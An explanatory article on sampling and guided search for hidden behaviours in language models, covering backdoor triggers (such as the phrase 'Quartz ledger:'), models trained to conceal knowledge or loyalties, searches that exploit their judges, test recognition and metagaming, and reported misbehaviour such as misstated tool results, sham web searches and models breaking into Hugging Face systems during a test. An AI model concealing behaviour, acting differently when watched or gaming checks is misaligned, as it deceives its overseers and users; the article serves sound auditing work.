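# Random Sampling and Guided Search for Finding Hidden Behaviours in AI Models

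## What a search for hidden behaviour involves

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers audit such models before release, usually by sending them prompts and examining the responses. A model can pass thousands of these tests and still do something harmful on a handful of inputs that nobody thought to try. A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary testing misses because it is rare, it needs a particular input to trigger it, or the model conceals it. There are far too many possible prompts to check them all, so an auditor searching for hidden behaviours has to decide where to look first and how much each result should influence the next attempt.

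The auditor usually starts from a target behaviour, the kind of output or action they are looking for. To check whether a response shows that behaviour, they use a judge, which may be a written rule, a classifier or a second language model. A hit is a prompt and response in which the behaviour occurs.

### How a model produces a response

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested models with vocabularies ranging from 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. A prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that"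 0.08. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different responses, and a few of those may be both very unlikely and very bad.

The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each token. To turn logits into probabilities, the system exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the results. It first divides the logits by a setting called the sampling temperature, T, so a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Machine Learning Mastery's *Decoding Strategies and Output Control* explains that a low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. If the four words above were the whole vocabulary and their probabilities held at temperature 1, a temperature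 of 0.5 would cut "that" from 8 per cent to 2, and a temperature of 2 would raise it to 15. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so a test at that setting can miss behaviour that users meet at temperature 1.

Some search methods also need the gradient of an output score with respect to the input, which measures how quickly the score changes as the input changes slightly. Text cannot change slightly, because each position holds either one token or another. Researchers therefore usually represent each position as a long row of zeros with a single one marking the token present, and take derivatives with respect to those entries. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats each derivative as a linear estimate of how much a target token's logit would change if a different token stood at that position.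 For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, one calculation gives a million estimates. These are rough, and they fail when one token's effect depends on the others. Computing them requires white-box access (to the model's weights, activations and gradients), so they are unavailable to an auditor with black-box access, who sees only prompts and responses.

### Why a behaviour stays hidden

Accidental failures are unintended side effects of training. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models with public weights. Some are fairly benign, such as making up a name for the user or answering an English question in Russian, and others are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines a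 Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to run any. The paper's own test prompts did not produce this behaviour, and only an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. The paper also examines a Gemma model that expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation, so single-question tests miss it.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains or edits into a model so that a chosen feature of the input, the trigger, switches it on. In Khilar's example, the model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this kind succeeds nearly every time the trigger is present and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged when it is absent. The phrase is four tokens long,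 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token sequences, so there is almost no chance of guessing it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a similar but harmless backdoor, in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

Triggers need not be fixed phrases. In one model from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the behaviour appears only when the user both asks about policy and claims a federal position. An auditor using ordinary language could come across this combination by chance, but would not come across an arbitrary string that way. However, an auditor who tested each condition separately would see only unremarkable responses and wrongly clear the model.

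A model can also conceal goals or knowledge that affect its answers often. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to answer first-person questions as though it knew the user's gender, but to deny knowing it when asked directly. The knowledge affects many answers, but each one looks innocuous, so reading more of them may not help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, similarly built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it does not admit to when asked directly.

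The categories overlap. For example, another model that Cywiński and colleagues trained follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, which works as a trigger, and never reveals what the instruction was. The distinction still matters because taking more samples is a sensible way to find a rare accident but a poor way to find a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger phrase, and it may not help at all if the behaviour is already visible but nobody recognises it.

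### Rare prompts and rare responses

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt causes it only once in many samples. The elicitation probability distinguishes these cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a response sampled from one fixed prompt shows the behaviour.

Two imaginary models, tested on the same pool of one million prompts, can have the same overall rate of harmful responses but need different searches. Model A always gives a harmful response to ten of the prompts and never to the others. Model B gives a harmful response to any prompt in the pool once in 100,000 samples. For either model, a single response to a randomly drawn prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. Sampling one random prompt 100,000 times yields one harmful response on average from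 Model B, but almost certainly none from Model A, because the prompt is unlikely to be one of the ten. Once an auditor has found one of the ten, though, repeating it produces a harmful response from Model A every time, whereas repeating a prompt that produced a harmful response from Model B will usually produce a harmless one.

Real models mix the two. The overall rate is the average elicitation probability across the input distribution, which is the specified source of the test prompts, so changing the source changes the rate. Backdoors resemble Model A, as do many WeirdChat entries, where the right prompt produces the behaviour in anywhere from 1 per cent to nearly all of the responses.

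In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a single response per request can miss. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 per cent to 17.9 per cent. Many safety tests collect only one response per prompt, which in this study made Llama and Qwen look equally safe and all three models look much safer than they were.

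These counts depend heavily on how accurately the classifier judges responses. A classifier that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for about 63 per cent of requests at that sample size. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the classifier makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's refusals. But if a behaviour is rare enough, false hits can still outnumber real ones.

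Behaviours too rare to show up in testing can still occur once a model is deployed. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the elicitation probabilities of n queries are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one hit among them is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which approaches certainty as n grows even when every p is tiny. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which produce one harmful output a day on average. Larger samples can catch rarer behaviours, but they still miss some that would occur in deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model, and puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur about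 once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour that frequent would occur 5,000 times daily.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. An unexpected switch to Russian 5,000 times a day is a nuisance, but some behaviours are serious even if they happen once. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. An average rate also doesn't show who is harmed. If a model fails like Model A, a person whose circumstances lead them to one of the ten bad prompts gets the harmful response every time.

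### Four different aims

People searching for a behaviour may have different goals, and a method that works for one goal can be useless for another.

Sometimes a search needs to find only one example of a behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT*, an automated auditing pipeline, takes the view that an example is more useful than a probability, because developers can inspect the transcript to diagnose the cause and then train the behaviour out. *BLOOM-WILT* adds the condition that the model would actually have produced the transcript. A prompt that no user would ever type shows little more than that a failure is possible.

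Estimating how often hits occur is a separate task from finding them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail, concentrates on prompts that work and so does not show how probable failure was to begin with. If a search makes 500 attempts and scores 200 hits, the 40 per cent is the search's success rate, not the model's failure rate in ordinary use. A probability can also be estimated without finding a hit. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives one particular string, but treating the output as random puts the probability at one in 2²⁵⁶.

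An auditor may instead want hits that are representative of how the model fails. Xun and colleagues formalise this as sampling from the behaviour posterior, which is the model's distribution of responses restricted to those that show the behaviour. If a response y has probability p(y) and the behaviour has probability p(S), the posterior probability of y is p(y)/p(S) if it shows the behaviour and zero otherwise. Suppose that nine in ten of a model's profane responses are mild and one in ten is abusive. A method that returns only abusive responses has a perfect hit rate but misrepresents how the model usually fails. Sampling from the model and discarding the misses gives representative hits, but requires an average of 1/p(S) samples per hit, or 100,000 for a one-in-100,000 behaviour.

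All of these aims assume that someone has already named the behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its tool, which measures the frequency and severity of a behaviour that a researcher specifies, from open-ended auditing, which starts without one. OpenAI's replayed conversations contained a case of the open-ended kind, for which no one can write a precise judge in advance: a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

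### From undirected sampling to guided search

The methods differ in how much earlier results, scores or gradients determine the next input. Undirected sampling draws prompts from a fixed source, or many responses from one prompt, without using earlier results. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which hits are common, then weights each hit by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. Staged sampling, which Eshra and colleagues use, sets a series of rising severity thresholds and generates new samples from those that passed the last one. Three stages, each with a one-in-ten pass rate, can reach a one-in-a-thousand event.

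In a more guided search, a language model writes the prompts and uses the judge's scores to revise its approach, as the auditor in *BLOOM-WILT* does. Other researchers train the prompt-writing model, sometimes by reinforcement learning that rewards hits. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to search for prompts that induce a chosen behaviour. Gradient-guided search is the most tightly steered because it uses derivatives to pick individual token changes that should raise a score.

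Other methods change the model instead of the prompt. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common. Kane and colleagues retrain a small fraction of the parameters on examples of the behaviour, reasoning that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it faster than one that does not.

Strong guidance requires a partial-credit signal, a quantity that rises as an input gets closer to triggering the behaviour. Such a signal may exist for only some targets. Xun and colleagues observe that most behaviours either occur or don't, as when an agent attempts to hack a website or does not. In one model from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, however, the probability of the behaviour rises with how strongly racist the prompt is, so a search could in principle use that increase to find prompts more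 likely to trigger it. Without such a signal, a guided search is little better than an undirected one until it first triggers the behaviour.

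## Defining the behaviour, the inputs and the judge before searching

A search can return only outputs that its judge accepts, from prompts that it can reach. An auditor therefore has to settle the target behaviour, the input distribution, the access to the model and the budget before starting. An auditor who leaves these open until the first results arrive can adjust them, even unintentionally, until the model looks as safe or as dangerous as expected. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed the instructions for each grader before measuring any rates, then reused them unchanged on real traffic after release.

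### Turning a concern into a target behaviour

A concern such as "the model deceives people" is too broad for a judge to apply. *Toward a public science of model behavior* describes the usual remedy, which is to pick a measurable behaviour as a proxy for the broader tendency and write a rubric that defines it as objectively as possible. Williams and colleagues track several kinds of deception separately, including misstating tool results and claiming to be working in the background. In GPT-5.4's traffic, misstated tool results occurred in 207 of every 100,000 responses and claims of background work in 8. A single rate for "deception" would have hidden almost any change in how often the model claimed to be working in the background.

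Narrow definitions are easier to judge but may no longer match the original concern. Xun and colleagues define each behaviour in their benchmark by a text pattern, so a response counts as "profanity" only if it contains one particular swear word. A computer can apply that rule to a billion responses without error, but it misses any abusive response that avoids the word.

An auditor's access also limits which behaviours they can define. In the OpenAI study, a model counts as fabricating facts if it presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it is not. Outside auditors usually cannot see that reasoning. They could count false statements instead, but that would include honest mistakes. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in one test, the average error across the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference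 was not statistically significant.

### Choosing the input distribution

Besides replaying ordinary conversations, OpenAI tests its models on Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues give these rates of disallowed content, here converted to the same unit:

| Category | Ordinary traffic, per 100,000 responses | Challenging Prompts, per 100,000 responses |
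|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21,000 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16,900 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 |

Violent content was about 1,200 times as common on the hard prompts as in ordinary traffic. But no single factor converts the rates in one column to those in the other, because non-violent wrongdoing was nearly as common as violence in ordinary traffic and never appeared on the hard prompts. Different graders may have scored the two columns, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not a 1,200-fold increase in one row and a drop to zero in another.

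The hard prompts also did poorly at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 responses in traffic but rose from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent on the hard prompts. Across three releases, 13 category rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts predicted the direction of 7 of these changes, and the replayed conversations predicted 12. An auditor who wants one example of a failure should still start with the hard prompts, but they don't measure how often users will encounter it.

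Eshra and colleagues show how much the choice of inputs can change a result. They turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, using a language model's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) to choose the tokens. With prompts built from its own embeddings, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced a response of 20,000 tokens or more 54.5 per cent of the time. With prompts built from the embeddings of a small Qwen model, Nemotron did so 0.93 per cent of the time. They conclude that a model has no intrinsic failure rate, and that a new input distribution defines a new quantity to measure.

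Those prompts are mostly gibberish, but results also differ between more ordinary sources of prompts. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), every model tested made up software packages more often on questions written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The paper treats the Stack Overflow rates as lower bounds on the rates in deployment. That follows only if real users' questions trigger the error at least as often as the forum's questions do, which the comparison doesn't establish.

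Inputs can also reveal that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it will fail less often in tests than in deployment.

Real traffic avoids much of this problem, but few outside auditors have any. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a usable substitute. Estimates based on it differed from the true production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. OpenAI's private data excluded business customers, programmatic access and conversations with file attachments, so the rates do not cover them.

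### Yes-or-no judges and graded scores

The simplest judge labels each response a hit or a miss. A graded judge gives each response a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold for a hit. Eshra and colleagues use response length as one score, with a threshold of 20,000 tokens. A 5,000-token response is a miss, but it scores higher than a 500-token one, so the scores can guide a search before it finds a hit.

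To score how repetitive a response is, they list every sequence of two, three and four consecutive items in it, and calculate the fraction of sequences of each length that are distinct. The score is 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where D₂, D₃ and D₄ are those fractions. A response that never repeats a sequence scores 0, and one stuck in a loop scores close to 1. If half the sequences of each length were distinct, the score would be 0.875, below the 0.99 needed to count as a hit.

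Length and repetition can be measured directly, but most behaviours have no such natural scale. An auditor could ask a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how close an agent came to hacking a website, but an agent that discussed hacking at length and did nothing might score higher than one that quietly began scanning for weaknesses. Xun and colleagues argue that a graded signal needs careful design for each behaviour, so a method that depends on one may do worse in realistic settings. Their benchmark therefore supplies only yes-or-no labels, which makes it a demanding test and leaves out methods that might do well on behaviours with a natural scale.

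### How a guided search exploits its judge

A guided search steers towards the judge's mistakes, because a response that the judge wrongly accepts earns the same reward as a real hit, whereas undirected sampling encounters those mistakes only by chance. If the model rarely shows the behaviour and the judge has a fault that is easy to trigger, the search will probably find the fault before it finds the behaviour.

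This happened to the developers of Rainbow Teaming, an automated system that repeatedly modifies prompts and keeps the most successful ones. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the first version scored responses with a reward model, a model trained to rate text. The search found prompts that made the reward model rate safe responses as unsafe, then built more prompts from them. The developers switched to a judge that compares responses with one another, which was harder to fool. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated prompt optimiser that raised its scores by opening every explanation with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge rewarded.

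Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem while compiling WeirdChat. Their judge, the language model Gemma 4 31B, follows a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. Under an early rubric, advice to put ice on the skin counted as encouraging self-harm. The automated search exploited such gaps, especially when the real behaviour was hard to produce.

To improve each rubric, they first ran the search with a draft version, and a person labelled whether each transcript it collected showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed with the person, a language-model agent rewrote the rubric to match the person's labels. They repeated this until the judge consistently agreed with the human labels.

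The procedure focuses human effort on the judge's faults that a search exploits. It is less suited to finding hits that the judge wrongly rejects, because a search guided by the rubric is not steered towards them. Agreement with human labels on the transcripts used for repair can also overstate the judge's accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned to 80 per cent agreement with human labels on 15 code repositories reached only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54. An auditor should therefore keep some labelled transcripts out of the repair process and test the finished rubric on them.

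The labels can be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the annotator rather than accuracy. *REPRO* (2026) acknowledges that, for its own automated attacks, checking a sample of successes with the judge that guided the search cannot put a limit on how many are false. Setting that limit requires a person or a separate judge that the search could not have exploited.

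### False alarms among rare hits

An accurate judge can produce mostly false hits even when nothing is exploiting it. Suppose an auditor collects one million responses and the behaviour occurs in one of every 100,000. The judge catches 90 per cent of real hits and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags nine of the ten real hits and about 1,000 other responses. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses is real, and the raw count makes the behaviour look about a hundred times as common as it is.

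Gupta and colleagues found that scores from their Bloom tool correlate strongly with their own hand labels. That is reassuring for common behaviours, but a judge that matches human labels almost all the time can still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which matters when the behaviour is rare.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which estimates how much of what Pinterest users see breaks the site's rules. If θ is the true rate, r the share of real hits that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, the measured rate is m = rθ + f(1 − θ). When the behaviour is rare, most of m comes from the second term, the false alarms. In the example above, missed hits lower the count of real hits by a tenth, while false alarms multiply the total by a hundred. Dobi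 and colleagues therefore tune their judge mainly to reduce false alarms, subject to a minimum for r.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction, θ = (m − f)/(r − f). An auditor can estimate r and f from a small set of responses with known labels, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines such a set with a much larger one that only the judge has labelled. With exact values of m, r and f, the correction recovers the true rate of 1 in 100,000. But if the auditor estimates f at 0.09 per cent instead of 0.1, the corrected rate is 12 in 100,000, and an estimate of 0.11 per cent gives a negative rate. Measuring f to within about 10 per cent would take roughly 100 false alarms, which means hand-labelling about 100,000 responses. The correction is useful when real hits are at least about as common as false alarms, but here they are far rarer.

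Rechecking only the flagged responses is more practical, because a person can read 1,009 responses but not a million. A second judge could shorten the list first. If it kept 90 per cent of the real hits and 1 per cent of the false alarms, about eight real hits and ten false ones would remain. This estimate assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, but Dobi and colleagues report that their false alarms are rarely innocuous and typically sit close to the policy's line, where a second judge is also likely to make mistakes. Rechecking also cannot recover the tenth real hit, which the first judge never flagged.

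Resampling tests the prompt instead of the response. The auditor draws new responses to each flagged prompt, for example 100. If the prompt produces the behaviour 30 per cent of the time, the judge should flag about 27 of the new responses, whereas a prompt flagged by accident should average 0.1 flags. The new estimate must exclude the original response, because that response is why the auditor chose the prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) also tests whether failures depend on a prompt's exact wording. It generates 20 rephrased versions of each of the 45 top prompts from a search and samples 100 responses to each version, for 90,000 in all. The failures mostly recurred in tens of per cent of responses, and rephrasing lowered the rate only slightly.

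Resampling does not always separate real hits from false ones. If a judge mistakes harmless advice about ice for the target behaviour, it will keep flagging a prompt that keeps producing such advice, so someone still has to read a few of the responses. A real hit from a prompt with a tiny elicitation probability may not recur, so it should not be discarded for that reason.

### Counting the cost

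Comparisons of search methods often count only steps or queries to the target model, which favours methods that do a lot of computation between queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the total arithmetic operations used by the target model, the gradient calculations, any helper model that writes prompts, and the judge. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and the backward pass that computes a gradient takes about twice as many.

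To succeed on half of the test cases on Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient-guided method needed about ten times as much computation as having a helper model rewrite prompts. Each gradient-guided step computed a gradient and tested 128 candidate prompts, but all of this counts as one step. Judging also took a lot of computation, because the judge processed roughly 2,000 tokens to assess a response of 180 to 320 tokens. By the paper's formula, a judge as large as the target would need about six to twelve times as much computation as generating the response.

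Xun and colleagues count runs of the target model and of samplers built from it but omit calls to other models, and acknowledge that this understates the computation used by methods that rely on a helper model to write prompts. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, records queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and reports these separately for finding a prompt and for sampling responses to it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that one standard gradient-guided method uses less than 0.01 per cent of its computation to sample its single final response.

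Human time should be recorded separately. At two minutes each, the 1,009 flagged responses in the earlier example would take about 34 hours to read, or nearly four hours for each real hit, in addition to the time spent on labelling for the rubric. A fair cost per hit is the total spending, including human time, divided by the number of confirmed hits. The total should include runs that found nothing, since the auditor could not have known in advance which ones to skip.

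## Random sampling: what it finds and what it can rule out

The simplest search draws prompts at random from the input distribution, collects one response to each and counts the hits, which are the responses a judge marks as showing the behaviour. If the judge makes no mistakes, the share of hits is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour's rate, meaning it may be too high or too low in any one sample but is right on average. A guided search loses this property because it favours prompts that look promising. However, random sampling needs a very large number of draws to find a rare behaviour.

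### How many draws a rare behaviour takes

If each draw has probability p of producing a hit, it misses with probability 1 − p. When the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the average number of hits in a sample of that size. A behaviour that occurs once in a million draws gives these figures:

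| Draws | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

A million draws miss a one-in-a-million behaviour more than a third of the time, and an auditor needs about three million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

The same formula gives an upper bound on a behaviour's rate when a sample contains no hits. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95 per cent of samples that size would contain a hit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful responses on AdvBench could still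 have a rate as high as 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. If its true rate were one in 1,000, it would give no harmful responses on the test 59 per cent of the time. Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

The bound is also weaker if the judge misses real hits. If the judge catches only half of them and flags none in n samples, the upper limit on the rate is 6/n instead of 3/n.

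### New prompts or more responses

The formula assumes independent draws, but many test sets include variants of the same prompt or several responses to each one. Model A from the first section always fails on ten prompts in a pool of a million. If an auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random and samples each 1,000 times, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the resulting million responses include any to those ten prompts. A million separate random draws from the pool would almost certainly include at least one of the ten.

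Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their results. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 520 AdvBench requests would then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent. This is an approximation, but any positive correlation raises the upper bound when a sample finds no cases of the behaviour.

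Kaur also shows how a published result can obscure which rate it measures. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled from each, which is a rate of 1.2 per cent per prompt. Users would experience the rate per response, but nobody can work that out because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

Repeated sampling has diminishing returns when prompts differ widely in their elicitation probabilities. For a single prompt with probability p, the chance of no hit in k responses is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of no hit is 1/(k + 1),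 so 99 responses per prompt leave 1 per cent of the prompts without a hit, and reducing that to 0.1 per cent takes 999. For a prompt with a probability of one half, the chance of no hit falls to about 0.1 per cent after ten responses. The average declines slowly because a few prompts have very small probabilities and are likely to remain without a hit after the others have had one.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in data from several leading models given harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It eventually complied with every request, so there were no persistently refused requests to slow the curve.

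If an auditor wants a single hit and can sample a fixed number of responses, new prompts are on average at least as good as repeats. They are equally good if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, and better if the probabilities differ. Repeats are still necessary for measuring how often a particular prompt fails.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the largest published test of how well random sampling predicts behaviour after release. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. Graders built on GPT-5 then checked the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern misalignment,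 such as misstating tool results. After GPT-5.4's release, the same graders measured the real rates. The study also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and in total used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content (92 per cent), while the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54 per cent). When small changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 (74 per cent) against 16 (59 per cent). OpenAI reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

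The replays did less well against the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that replays would beat this assumption, but the test did not support it (p = 0.66). The replays were closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is some help because developers most need to know about large changes, but before release nobody knows which categories will change that much.

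The replay forecasts were more accurate than the estimates based on the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised the replay forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

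The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for the sham web searches described in the first section. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the replays predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

Chance cannot explain an error of that size. With about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to three or four hits, while the real rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the replay system and the live product, which more replays would not have fixed. To check, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes differences in the prompts. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful replay system, their largest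 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Faithful replay is harder for agents, because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' outputs. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4, given pairs of real and simulated sessions and told to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. Simulated sessions that look real to a judge could still give inaccurate misalignment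 rates, but when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were similar to the real ones.

Outside auditors can run the same procedure on WildChat, with the larger errors described in the previous section. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations per model correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI reports in a companion post that accuracy fell most for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where people's use of the models has changed most since WildChat was collected. Finding no cases of a behaviour in 100,000 conversations rules out only rates above 3 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning about being tested at a real rate of 2.2 per 100,000, so a sample of that size could miss it.

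### Tests that the model does not recognise

Replays also lack most of the cues that let a model recognise ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests.

A model may be able to recognise a test without that affecting what it does, so Williams and colleagues also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. They looked for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about oversight:

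| Source of conversations | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 76.0% |

A second model rated how much the metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real use. OpenAI's research post on metagaming also notes that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

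However, Williams and colleagues measured awareness by testing GPT-5.2 on replays of its own conversations. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier responses in each conversation come from its predecessor, and the new model might notice that they do not sound like its own. Replays also cannot replace artificial tests, because ordinary conversations give a model few opportunities to scheme. Artificial tests create those opportunities, which is partly why they are easy to recognise.

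### Failures nobody has named

Random sampling is also well suited to finding behaviours that nobody thought to look for. Because nobody chose the prompts to elicit a particular failure, an auditor can search the same sample again for something new. The difficulty is that a person or a model has to notice the behaviour.

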